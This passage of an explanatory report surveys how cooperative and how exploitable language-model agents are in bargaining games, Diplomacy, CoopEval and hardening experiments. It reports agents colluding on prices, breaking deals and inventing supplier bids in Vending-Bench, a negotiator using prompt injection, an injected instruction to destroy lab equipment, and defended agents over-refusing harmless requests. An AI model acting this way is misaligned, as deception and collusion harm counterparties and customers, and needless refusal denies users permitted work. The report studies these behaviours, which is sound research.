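A designer might let an agent adapt to any impartial norm and no others. The agent would then refuse (1, 11) in the earlier example, and a partner could not pass off simple greed as a norm. But an agent can still lose a lot by adapting to an impartial norm. If the choice is between (100, 1) and (2, 2), an agent in the first position that agrees to maximize the minimum payoff gives up 98 so that its partner can gain 1. If the choice is between (10, 0.1) and (5, 5), an agent in the second position that agrees to maximize the sum of payoffs gets 0.1 instead of 5.

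Some rules limit the loss, such as maximizing the product of the gains or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the best they could hope for. If the agents can use lotteries, both rules guarantee each side at least half of the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal. In the supplier game, both select the coin toss, which gives each firm three quarters of its best result. An agent that adapts only among such rules can't lose very much, but it will still get nothing from a partner that rigidly maximizes the sum or the minimum instead. Each norm the designer adds lets the agent agree with more sincere partners, but it also gives insincere partners another excuse to ask for more.

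Insincere partners can also keep to the agreed norm and lie about their payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which firms rarely do. Under the sum, B could claim three times its real savings, and the second supplier would then win by 8 to 7. Under the minimum, A could claim only a quarter of its real savings, and the first supplier would win. The product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution don't change when a player multiplies all its payoffs by the same number, so these lies fail, but others work. For example, if B claims that the first supplier would save it nothing, the second supplier always wins under the product, and B gets 2 instead of 1.5.

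### Agents that can read each other's code

A later result shows how agents can recover part of the loss without becoming exploitable. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that are computer programs and can read each other's code before they act. Each program has a default, such as insisting on its favourite supplier. If the defaults would clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists share any outcomes, both programs carry out one of them, and otherwise they keep to their defaults.

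DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player should always be willing to accept at least the point where each side gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the supplier game, that point is (2, 1). Players who follow this rule can both count on at least these payoffs, which are the best that two equilibrium policies with opposed norms can reach. A can safely offer this point because B would get no more than it gets with A's favourite supplier, so B has no new reason to hold out.

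The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The programs must read each other's code exactly, and each player must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Companies are unlikely to show each other the weights and instructions of their negotiating agents, and even someone who read them could not reliably predict what a language model will do. The original conflict also returns for payoffs above (2, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players with mistaken beliefs about each other can remain stuck at (2, 1) even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

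### Language models and fairness

Stastny and colleagues suggested in 2021 that future agents might deliberate together about which principle to use. Language models can do this, and they can also agree on side payments. In the supplier game, the agents could choose the first supplier and have A pay B 1.5, which leaves each firm with 2.5. This deal has the highest sum, product and minimum, so all three norms select it. Both firms also do better than with the second supplier. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested failed to use money in this way to reduce inequality. Newer models may well do better, but an agent that doesn't think of a side payment will treat the supplier game as harder than it is.

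Experiments with games of this type have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of Bach or Stravinsky, the game on which the supplier example is based, and never learned to take turns as people usually do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 among 25 more recent models. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining, so a buyer can learn little about how a model bargains by testing it on the prisoner's dilemma.

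Letting agents talk doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), results in the same type of game varied widely with the model and the language of the conversation, although the experiment had few runs. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes two agents, both set to be aggressive, that bargained for five rounds over how to share a road. They adjusted their bids and kept justifying them, but came no closer to a workable division.

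Better information also has mixed effects. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of agents bargain over the price of a single good and scored each result from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split of the gains. Some pairs knew only whether a profitable price existed, while others knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. Exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17, even though it led Grok's agents to propose more balanced prices. An even split is consistent with maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of the two agents' gains in this game, so disagreement about what is fair can't explain the failures. Erdogan and colleagues had told the agents to maximize their own gains, and some apparently tried to do so by holding out.

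Agents that serve people also have to deal with human norms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people who traded chips tended to offer one for one, while agents based on GPT-4o often offered more chips than they asked for in return. A statistical bargaining program captured the most surplus, even though others frequently rejected its offers. An agent tuned to bargain like that program could make proposals that a person finds greedy but that the agent would not classify as unfair.

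Disagreement is easier to settle before the parties know which rule will favour them. If the two firms expect to be in each position equally often, maximizing the sum gives each an average of 2.5 per order, compared with 2.25 for the coin toss and 2 for maximizing the minimum, so both should prefer the sum. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) similarly asked groups of language agents to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in. In the main experiment, 29 of 33 groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, and 3 reached no agreement. Of the 34 human groups in the original study, 23 chose that principle and 7 reached no agreement.

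The agreement depended on which models and language were used. When Deck and colleagues used only Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models. With personas written in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Agents from different developers may therefore favor different norms, even when neither agent would gain from its own.

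These experiments can't show whether a model that gives way has recognized its partner's norm or would give way to anyone. *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, an essay on evaluating cooperation, recommends measuring an agent's understanding of norms separately from its exploitability, partly because current models' behaviour in simple games depends heavily on framing. In the supplier game, an evaluator could pair the model with a partner that sincerely follows the minimum and with an opportunist, and let them change places. A model that understands norms should stop giving way to the opportunist but not to the sincere partner.

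## How cooperative and how exploitable are language agents today?

A negotiating agent is often just a general-purpose language model with a set of instructions. Nobody has trained it to play generous tit-for-tat or to recognize a partner's norm, so researchers have to watch it play to learn how it treats partners. In an early attempt in 2023, Mukobi and colleagues used their Diplomacy benchmark to measure cooperation and exploitability separately in the same agents. The models they tested are long superseded, but few later studies have done the same.

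### Welfare Diplomacy

In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players move military units around a map of Europe to capture supply centres, and the first to hold 18 of them wins. Welfare Diplomacy has no winner. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each winter a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of units. A player with six centres and six units earns nothing that year. If it disbands all its units, it earns six points, but it can no longer defend its centres.

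Under the rules, players don't have to choose between points and safety. Mukobi and colleagues prove that, on a simplified map with at least six players, there is an equilibrium in which everyone disarms in the first winter if the game lasts more than three years. The players deter attacks by threatening to jointly seize the centres of anyone who breaks the peace.

The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, the rules and a prompt but no special training. Seven copies of a model played each other for ten game years, exchanging messages before they moved. The researchers measured cooperation by Nash welfare, the product of the players' average yearly points. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat a program that moved at random. Many of the others did no better than the random program, so the paper's claim that most of its agents attained high welfare seems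 overstated.

To measure exploitability, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that changes its behaviour twice. It starts by playing like GPT-4. After three years, or sooner if the other players are down to ten units in total, it switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. Once it has more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disarming and collecting points.

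A single exploiter profited from the other players' disarmament. When there were two, each gained less because they had to share the conquests. The victims kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours, failed to organize a defence and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker. Mukobi and colleagues call the victims' messages "extremely dovish and credulous". The size of the exploiters' gain is uncertain because the experiment included only one game for each set of exploiters, but the agents clearly lacked the joint punishment that makes disarming safe.

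### What an average score hides

An agent can do badly in mixed-motive games by trusting partners that exploit it or by failing to cooperate with partners that would have cooperated. Its average score doesn't show which mistake it made. Suppose an agent plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section against 13 partners, of which five play tit-for-tat and eight always defect. Always-cooperate earns 30 from each of the five and nothing from the rest, for a total of 150. Always-defect earns 14 from each of the five and 10 from each of the eight, also for a total of 150. Tit-for-tat earns 222. Ranking by total score would tie always-cooperate with always-defect, although the first needs to become less exploitable and the second more cooperative.

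Singh's tournament against 240 classical strategies avoids this problem in principle. Singh reports how often a model opens with cooperation, forgives a defection and retaliates. Games lasted either 50 rounds or an uncertain number, with a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models opened cooperatively, retaliated and forgave, as the best classical strategies do. They accumulated wins more slowly against adaptive strategies, which Singh takes as a hint that these opponents had found patterns to exploit.

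However, the tournament is weak evidence. The paper doesn't name the models, and it contradicts itself on whether they adapted faster than the ten human players. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. Against opponents with a fixed strategy, the models reportedly cooperated in 81% of rounds and averaged 4.25 points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4, even if its opponent never defects.

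*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that language models concede too much, give way to pressure and are swayed by opening offers. The researchers compared the models' results with the calculated equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games. That comparison can make cooperation look like exploitability. In a typical public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, so an agent that contributes its share departs from equilibrium by cooperating. The researchers also tested the models against rational and adversarial opponents, which is a better test of exploitability.

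In the 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine model variants divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They also treated the choice of negotiator as a game, to find which agents users would settle on if they could pick any of them, and how much one user could gain by switching. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had both the best balance of welfare and fairness and the lowest exploitability in this pool.

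The pool included a simple program called Tough, which bargained rigidly and exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A low score against such an opponent could mean that the model conceded everything, or that it refused to concede and got no deal. This kind of analysis also detects only the weaknesses that some strategy in the pool exploits.

Instructions can produce good reciprocity, at least in a small setting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents bid repeatedly for a resource, and both would have been better off if they had both bid less. The agents were prompted to signal cooperation with low bids, match a cooperative partner and punish an exploiter. Over runs of ten rounds, they lowered their bids together and settled near the highest joint payoff. In one run, an agent reasoned that it would gain more over time by keeping its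 bid low than by retaliating against a slightly higher bid. The experiment shows that the models can carry out a reciprocal strategy, but not whether they would choose one without these instructions.

### The same models under different rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, kept the models fixed and varied the rules of the game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Every model played with every other, and the prompt told each to maximize its own points. There were four games:

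- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game for three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense

When the players met only once, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Defection was the right answer given the instruction, so this result doesn't mean the models would defect against a partner they met repeatedly.

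Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw a new partner's record. A mediator could play on behalf of anyone who asked it to, following a plan that everyone knew in advance. A contract let players agree on payments that depended on their moves.

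The table shows the models' average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually moved to the models that earned more.

| | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with records of the partner's past partners** | 0.23 | – |
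| **Reputation, with the partner's own record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Some of these gaps, such as that between the two kinds of reputation, are smaller than the paper's error margins, but the gap between no mechanism and contracts is not in doubt. In theory, the mechanisms should be equally good, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if players see the longer records. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in the folk theorem, so the models may not end up cooperating.

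Reputation had weak results largely because the models were poor cooperators. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all but the Gemini models defected in 50–100% of their decisions in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Later, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. That partner may have defected to justifiably punish somebody else, but the longer records that would reveal this did not help.

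The results in the last column improve because models that did badly lost their users during the simulation, not because any model learned to cooperate. A model's score depends on which other models are in the market, so one that earns well among poor players may lose that advantage once they are gone. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score when all models were equally common and the second-worst at the end.

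### How a contract makes cooperation safe

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays it 3 points. The game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns the agent 3 points whatever the partner does, so its security value rises from 1 to 3. A cooperator's security shortfall falls from 1 to zero. The partner's deviation gain falls from 2 to zero, because betraying a cooperator brings 2 points, less than the 3 from cooperating. An agent that cares only about its worst case would defect without the contract and cooperate under it, even though the agent itself is the same. Any payment above 2 points makes cooperation the better move whether the partner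 cooperates or defects.

Offering the contract is also safe, because it takes effect only if both sides accept. Otherwise, the agent can still defect and secure its 1 point.

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player that delegates alone. An agent that delegates gets 3 points if its partner also delegates, 1 if its partner defects, and 5 if its partner cooperates without delegating. Delegating never gives the agent less than defecting directly, and it gives 2 points more when the partner delegates.

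In *CoopEval*, the models had to write the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and then vote on them, which they mostly managed to do. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81% of those in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the rate was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. Mediators worked less well than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the best move but randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable".

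An agent can also be exploited through the terms of a contract it signs. A contract could require the agent to hand over 1.5 points whenever both sides cooperate, with a heavy enough fine for defecting. The agent would get 1.5 points and its partner 4.5, but the agent would still be better off signing than getting 1 point from mutual defection. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" there, though the error margin on its score is wide.

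Contracts also need someone to verify what happened and enforce payment. The two purchasing firms could agree on a fine for late pallets, since the carrier keeps records. It would be much harder to fine firm B's agent for exaggerating how badly it needs copper. Contracts therefore reduce the trade-off most where a third party can check the parties' actions, and much less where one side exploits the other through what it says about itself.

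### Warm and dominant negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job and the sale of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. A second model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance.

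Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue against another, warm agents also earned more points overall and created more value for both sides. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

Warm agents may average less per deal because they close deals that cold agents don't, rather than because they concede too much. Suppose a cold agent closes two deals worth 10 and 8 to it, and a warm agent closes the same two on the same terms and a third worth 3. The warm agent averages 7 per deal and the cold agent 9, although the warm agent earned 21 in total and the cold agent 18. The averages cover only closed deals, so they leave out the negotiation that ended without a deal for the cold agent.

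The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions, then pressed them on price. Its counterparts' ratings after each negotiation put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner reasoned at length before negotiating and was instructed to guard against revealing its plans. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings. Guarding its plans did not stop this agent from being a good partner. However, each pair met for only one negotiation at a time, so the competition can't show whether warm agents would attract exploiters in a longer relationship.

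Other bargaining experiments suggest that stronger models rarely fail to agree. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. Agents based on the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gain, ignoring delay, and those based on the weakest captured 91.0%. Agents seem weaker at securing good terms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that they tended to follow the other side's opening offer and concede step by step, without making each concession conditional on getting something back. Giving them a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers based on several small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions.

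Some of this weakness disappears as models become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games of dividing items, negotiating treaties and agreeing on budgets. More capable models increased the joint gain but also extracted more from weaker counterparts. Within the range of current leading models, play went from fair to exploitative. Gaps in capability mattered least in treaty negotiations, and giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. Even strong general-purpose models may be easy for a specialist to exploit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter negotiator extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4.

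### Agents that trade and run shops

The employees in Anthropic's classifieds market traded real belongings, and the company secretly varied which model represented them. It ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one version's deals counted. In two of the versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

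People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 for it and accepted $35.

Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Users may therefore not complain about an agent that concedes too much, so a developer that relies on customer satisfaction could miss the problem.

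Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. This seems to conflict with the result on dominance in the competition, but a market with 69 people may have been too small for a modest effect to show. The market also contained no agents that set out to cheat, and a test with ruthless sellers might have produced a larger gap between the models.

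Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a harsher simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and competes with the others, and the agents can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026 the competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to Reece (2026), who summarizes a TechCrunch report, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin on each bottle by less than 2%.

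TechFeed reported that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 a winning balance of $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a shop without competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals and invented supplier bids.

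These results overstate how readily the models would betray a partner in ordinary business. According to TechRepublic, the models' task was to make more money than the other models. An agent with that goal gains from a rival's loss even when it earns nothing itself, so the game is close to zero-sum. A purchasing agent normally has no reason to care whether its supplier makes a larger profit than it does.

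The simulation also shows why a welfare function has to include everyone affected. If all three agents had kept to the $2.15 floor, they would have cooperated well with one another at their customers' expense. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A benchmark that counted only the sellers' profits would reward such price-fixing as cooperation.

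A comparison in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests a trade-off between honesty and resistance to exploitation. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive tactics, but it also earned less. A post on Backlist attributes part of the lower earnings to poor robustness against adversarial agents, citing the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its behaviour and risks. Successive models differ in many ways, though, so the comparison can't show that honesty made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit.

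### Measuring both failings in the same agent

A high rate of agreement can hide an agent that gives too much away. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) addresses this with counterparts whose type, strategy and payoffs the researchers set in advance, so that they can trace a bad result to the agent. Four of the studies above measured how the same agents fared both with partners that took advantage of them and with partners that were willing to cooperate:

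| | With exploiters, defectors or rigid bargainers | With willing partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Mukobi and colleagues** | How much an exploiter gained | Nash welfare among copies |
| **Singh** | Retaliation after a defection | Opening cooperation and forgiveness |
| **Smithline and colleagues** | Exploitability by other strategies in the pool | Welfare and fairness |
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | Payoffs in single-shot games where most others defect | Responses to cooperation, and payoffs under each mechanism |

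*CoopEval*'s results for GPT-4o show that a model can be both exploitable and uncooperative. A score of 0 is the payoff from universal defection, which in all four games is also the most a player can guarantee itself, so a model that scores below 0 got less than it could have guaranteed. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 because it kept cooperating with defectors, and it would have averaged −0.34 once users had moved to other models. But it also contributed in only about a fifth of its decisions in the public goods game, and it regularly failed to hunt the stag when both players would have gained. Making GPT-4o more suspicious would address only its losses to defectors.

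In the bargaining study by Smithline and colleagues, however, GPT-4o was one of the two hardest models to exploit. The prompts and opponents differed between the studies, and the model versions may have too. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-4o only on dividing items would not have known that it would lose to simple defectors in the prisoner's dilemma.

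## Does hardening make language agents worse partners?

A developer can harden an agent by making it warier of every partner or by making it better at telling exploiters from well-meaning partners. Being warier of everyone protects the agent but harms well-meaning partners, a harm that better discrimination can mostly avoid. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. Such an agent has to tell the two kinds of partner apart, which is difficult when exploiters are rare.

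### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 firms want to trade with firm A, and 50 of them are exploiters. A's purchasing agent catches 90% of the exploiters, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the honest firms. It flags 45 exploiters and 95 honest firms, so only 32% of the flagged firms are exploiters, even though the agent judges 90% of firms correctly.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on what the agent does with the firms it flags. In the copper and aluminium order, A gets 30 from an honest swap, 18 if its partner lies successfully and 20 from halving everything. The table compares three policies:

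| | Honest partner | Exploiter | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust everyone** | 30 | 18 | 29.40 |
| **Halve the order with everyone** | 20 | 20 | 20.00 |
| **Halve the order only with flagged firms** | 29 | 19.8 | 28.54 |

Using the detector leaves A worse off than trusting everyone, because a successful lie costs A only 2 and a false alarm costs it 10. Each false alarm also costs the honest partner 10. Halving the order with flagged firms would benefit A if a successful lie cost it more than about 21, which might happen if the exploiter took payment and delivered nothing. It would also benefit A if more than about 36% of partners were exploiters, which could happen if A became known as an easy target.

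The result changes if A's agent can respond more mildly, by asking flagged firms to prove what they need. If the proof is conclusive, checking all 140 flagged firms is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than 0.64.

Making the agent more suspicious means lowering the threshold at which it flags a partner. If it then catches 98% of exploiters but flags 30% of honest firms, only 15% of the flagged firms are now exploiters. An agent that is better at telling the two apart would catch more exploiters without flagging more honest firms.

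Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested lie detectors on 1,000 messages from human games of Diplomacy. The senders had marked 80 of these as lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model prompted to judge each message, flagged 455, including just over half of the lies and 45% of the true messages. A flagged message was a lie 9.5% of the time, compared with 8% for any message, so the model was suspicious but barely able to tell lies from true messages.

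The researchers' own detector uses value estimates from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, to estimate how attractive each proposed deal would look to the recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain by deceiving the recipient. A classifier combines these estimates with the text of the message. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but missed the other 61 lies. In 41 of those, the detector had no explicit proposal to evaluate. Firm B's story about its production line is this type of lie, since it misstates a need without promising anything.

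### Defending a team of agents

The most direct experiment on whether hardening makes agents worse partners comes from computer security. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical research laboratory run by seven language agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a robot technician. After the team started work, an attacker sent one agent an instruction meant to make the team destroy its equipment. Agents that accepted the instruction often passed it on.

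The researchers compared four defences. Two were general instructions, one telling agents to beware of manipulation and the other also telling them to warn their colleagues. The other two, which the researchers call "vaccines", gave each agent a false memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it. In one of these, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. None of the defences mentioned the kind of attack used in the test.

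For each combination of model and defence, the researchers ran 36 simulated attacks. They also sent six harmless but unusual requests to 30 agents, each with a realistic message history. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models released by 2024. The averages in the second column are calculated from the results for each model and differ by up to 1.2 points from those printed in the paper.

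| | Attacks that failed | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| **Instruction to be wary** | 87.2% | 53.5% |
| **Instruction to be wary and warn others** | 87.8% | 59.9% |
| **Memory of refusing** | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| **Memory of refusing and warning others** | 90.0% | 87.7% |

The differences in protection between the defences are small compared with the margins of error, but the differences in helpfulness are not. Both instructions made agents refuse many more harmless requests, while the false memories had almost no effect on helpfulness. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to be wary and the memory of refusing each stopped all 36 attacks, but the model carried out only 26% of harmless requests with the instruction, compared with 92% with the memory.

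The instructions seem to have made agents suspicious of anything odd, whereas an example of an attack may have helped them recognize one. The results also depended on the model. With either instruction, GPT-3.5 stopped fewer attacks than with no defence and refused more harmless requests. The memory of refusing gave GPT-4o mini no extra protection, but the memory that included warning others raised its success rate from 50% to 86%.

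This experiment applies to mixed-motive settings only by analogy. The seven agents shared a goal, so refusing a harmless request benefited none of them. In a negotiation, refusing can be a reasonable way to get better terms. The attacker's instruction was also unambiguously harmful, while a trading partner's claim that it needs more copper may well be true. An example of one lie may not help an agent much if an honest partner could have sent the same message. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that compliance with odd requests is only a rough proxy for how well a team works together.

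More recent security studies also find that some defences reduce agents' usefulness more than others. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), every defence tested on a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks made agents refuse more of the harmless ones. *ATrust* (2026) reports that fixed limits on what an agent may trust often made it much less useful. A defence that adjusted those limits kept attack success below 5%, and in eight of ten settings agents using it completed more of their original tasks than undefended agents did.

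A defence can also make an agent less useful without making it more suspicious. In *ORBIT* (2026), the strictest defence had a separate model read outside material and pass on only summaries. It stopped every attack but reduced the completion rate on harmless tasks from 90.5% to 80.8%. On coding tasks, agents did worse because the summaries left out information they needed. Another defence, a monitor, wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless coding tasks, but the agents tried other approaches and completed all of them. A false alarm may do more harm in a negotiation, because a wrongly accused partner may not try again.

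### Training a model to resist persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) come closer to testing one agent, before and after training, with both harmful and helpful partners. They had pairs of models discuss trivia questions and explored several possible replies at each turn. They then trained models to prefer replies that led to more correct answers later in the conversation. One version learned only from cases in which it should have resisted its partner. A balanced version learned equally from such cases and from cases in which it should have given way.

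In half of the test cases, the model had the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and its partner was right. The table shows how often the model ended up with the right answer:

| | Partner was wrong | Partner was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, before training** | 27% | 59% |
| **Trained only to resist** | 55% | 19% |
| **Balanced training** | 62% | 60% |
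| **Llama 3.1 70B, before training** | 55% | 62% |
| **Trained only to resist** | 51% | 14% |
| **Balanced training** | 80% | 69% |

Training the smaller model only to resist misleading partners doubled its success with them but cut its success with helpful partners by two thirds. With balanced training, it resisted misleading partners even better and remained just as open to correction. The larger model did worse with both kinds of partner when trained only to resist, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all.

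A test that used only misleading partners would have hidden much of this damage. On a separate test of that kind, the larger model adopted false claims 61% of the time before training, 15% after training only to resist, and 23% after balanced training. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen the model trained only to resist, which rejected nearly all good advice.

This result shows that training can improve discrimination, but the models could compare a partner's claim with their own knowledge, which negotiators often can't do. The researchers could predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, mostly from how likely the model itself considered each answer. A purchasing agent usually doesn't know another firm's production schedule, so it would have to rely on records, past dealings or outside checks. The two sides in a trivia discussion also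 have no opposing interests, even when one argues for a wrong answer.

### Hardened, selfish or more capable

Most other evidence comes from experiments in which nobody set out to harden the agent. Researchers trained models to earn more, or compared models that reason at length with models that don't, and then looked at how much they cooperated. Less cooperation in such a test may mean that the agent has become more suspicious, more selfish or better at understanding the game. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the agent with different partners:

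| | With exploiters | With reciprocating partners | With partners that always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More suspicious** | Loses less | Makes fewer or smaller deals | Makes fewer or smaller deals |
| **More discriminating** | Loses less | Deals as before | Deals as before |
| **More selfish** | May lose as much as before | Cooperates only while it pays | Takes advantage of them |
| **More capable** | Often loses less | Finds better deals | Depends on its aims |

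*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) reports an early experiment that trained GPT-3.5 to divide books, hats and balls with a copy of itself. Each player's reward was its own score plus λ times the other player's score. With λ = 1 the game was fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player was rewarded only for its own score, and with λ = −1 the game was zero-sum. Training ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores.

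Training the model to maximize its own score (λ = 0) raised its average with human partners from 0.8 to 4.9 points out of 10. Nearly all of the gain came from reaching agreement more often. In games that ended in a deal, its scores with humans didn't improve during training. The share of its messages containing false or inconsistent statements also fell, from 27% to 6%. The model got better at following the rules and finishing negotiations, but there is little sign that it became harder to exploit or more selfish.

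After zero-sum training (λ = −1), by contrast, the model learned to agree with its own copies but routinely failed to agree with people, and it didn't improve against GPT-4. In the zero-sum version, either player can guarantee itself a score of 0 by refusing every deal, and neither can guarantee more. Refusing is therefore perfectly safe in that version, but it earns nothing under the original scoring. The failures may have had a simpler cause, however, since Liao and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted too closely to its own copies.

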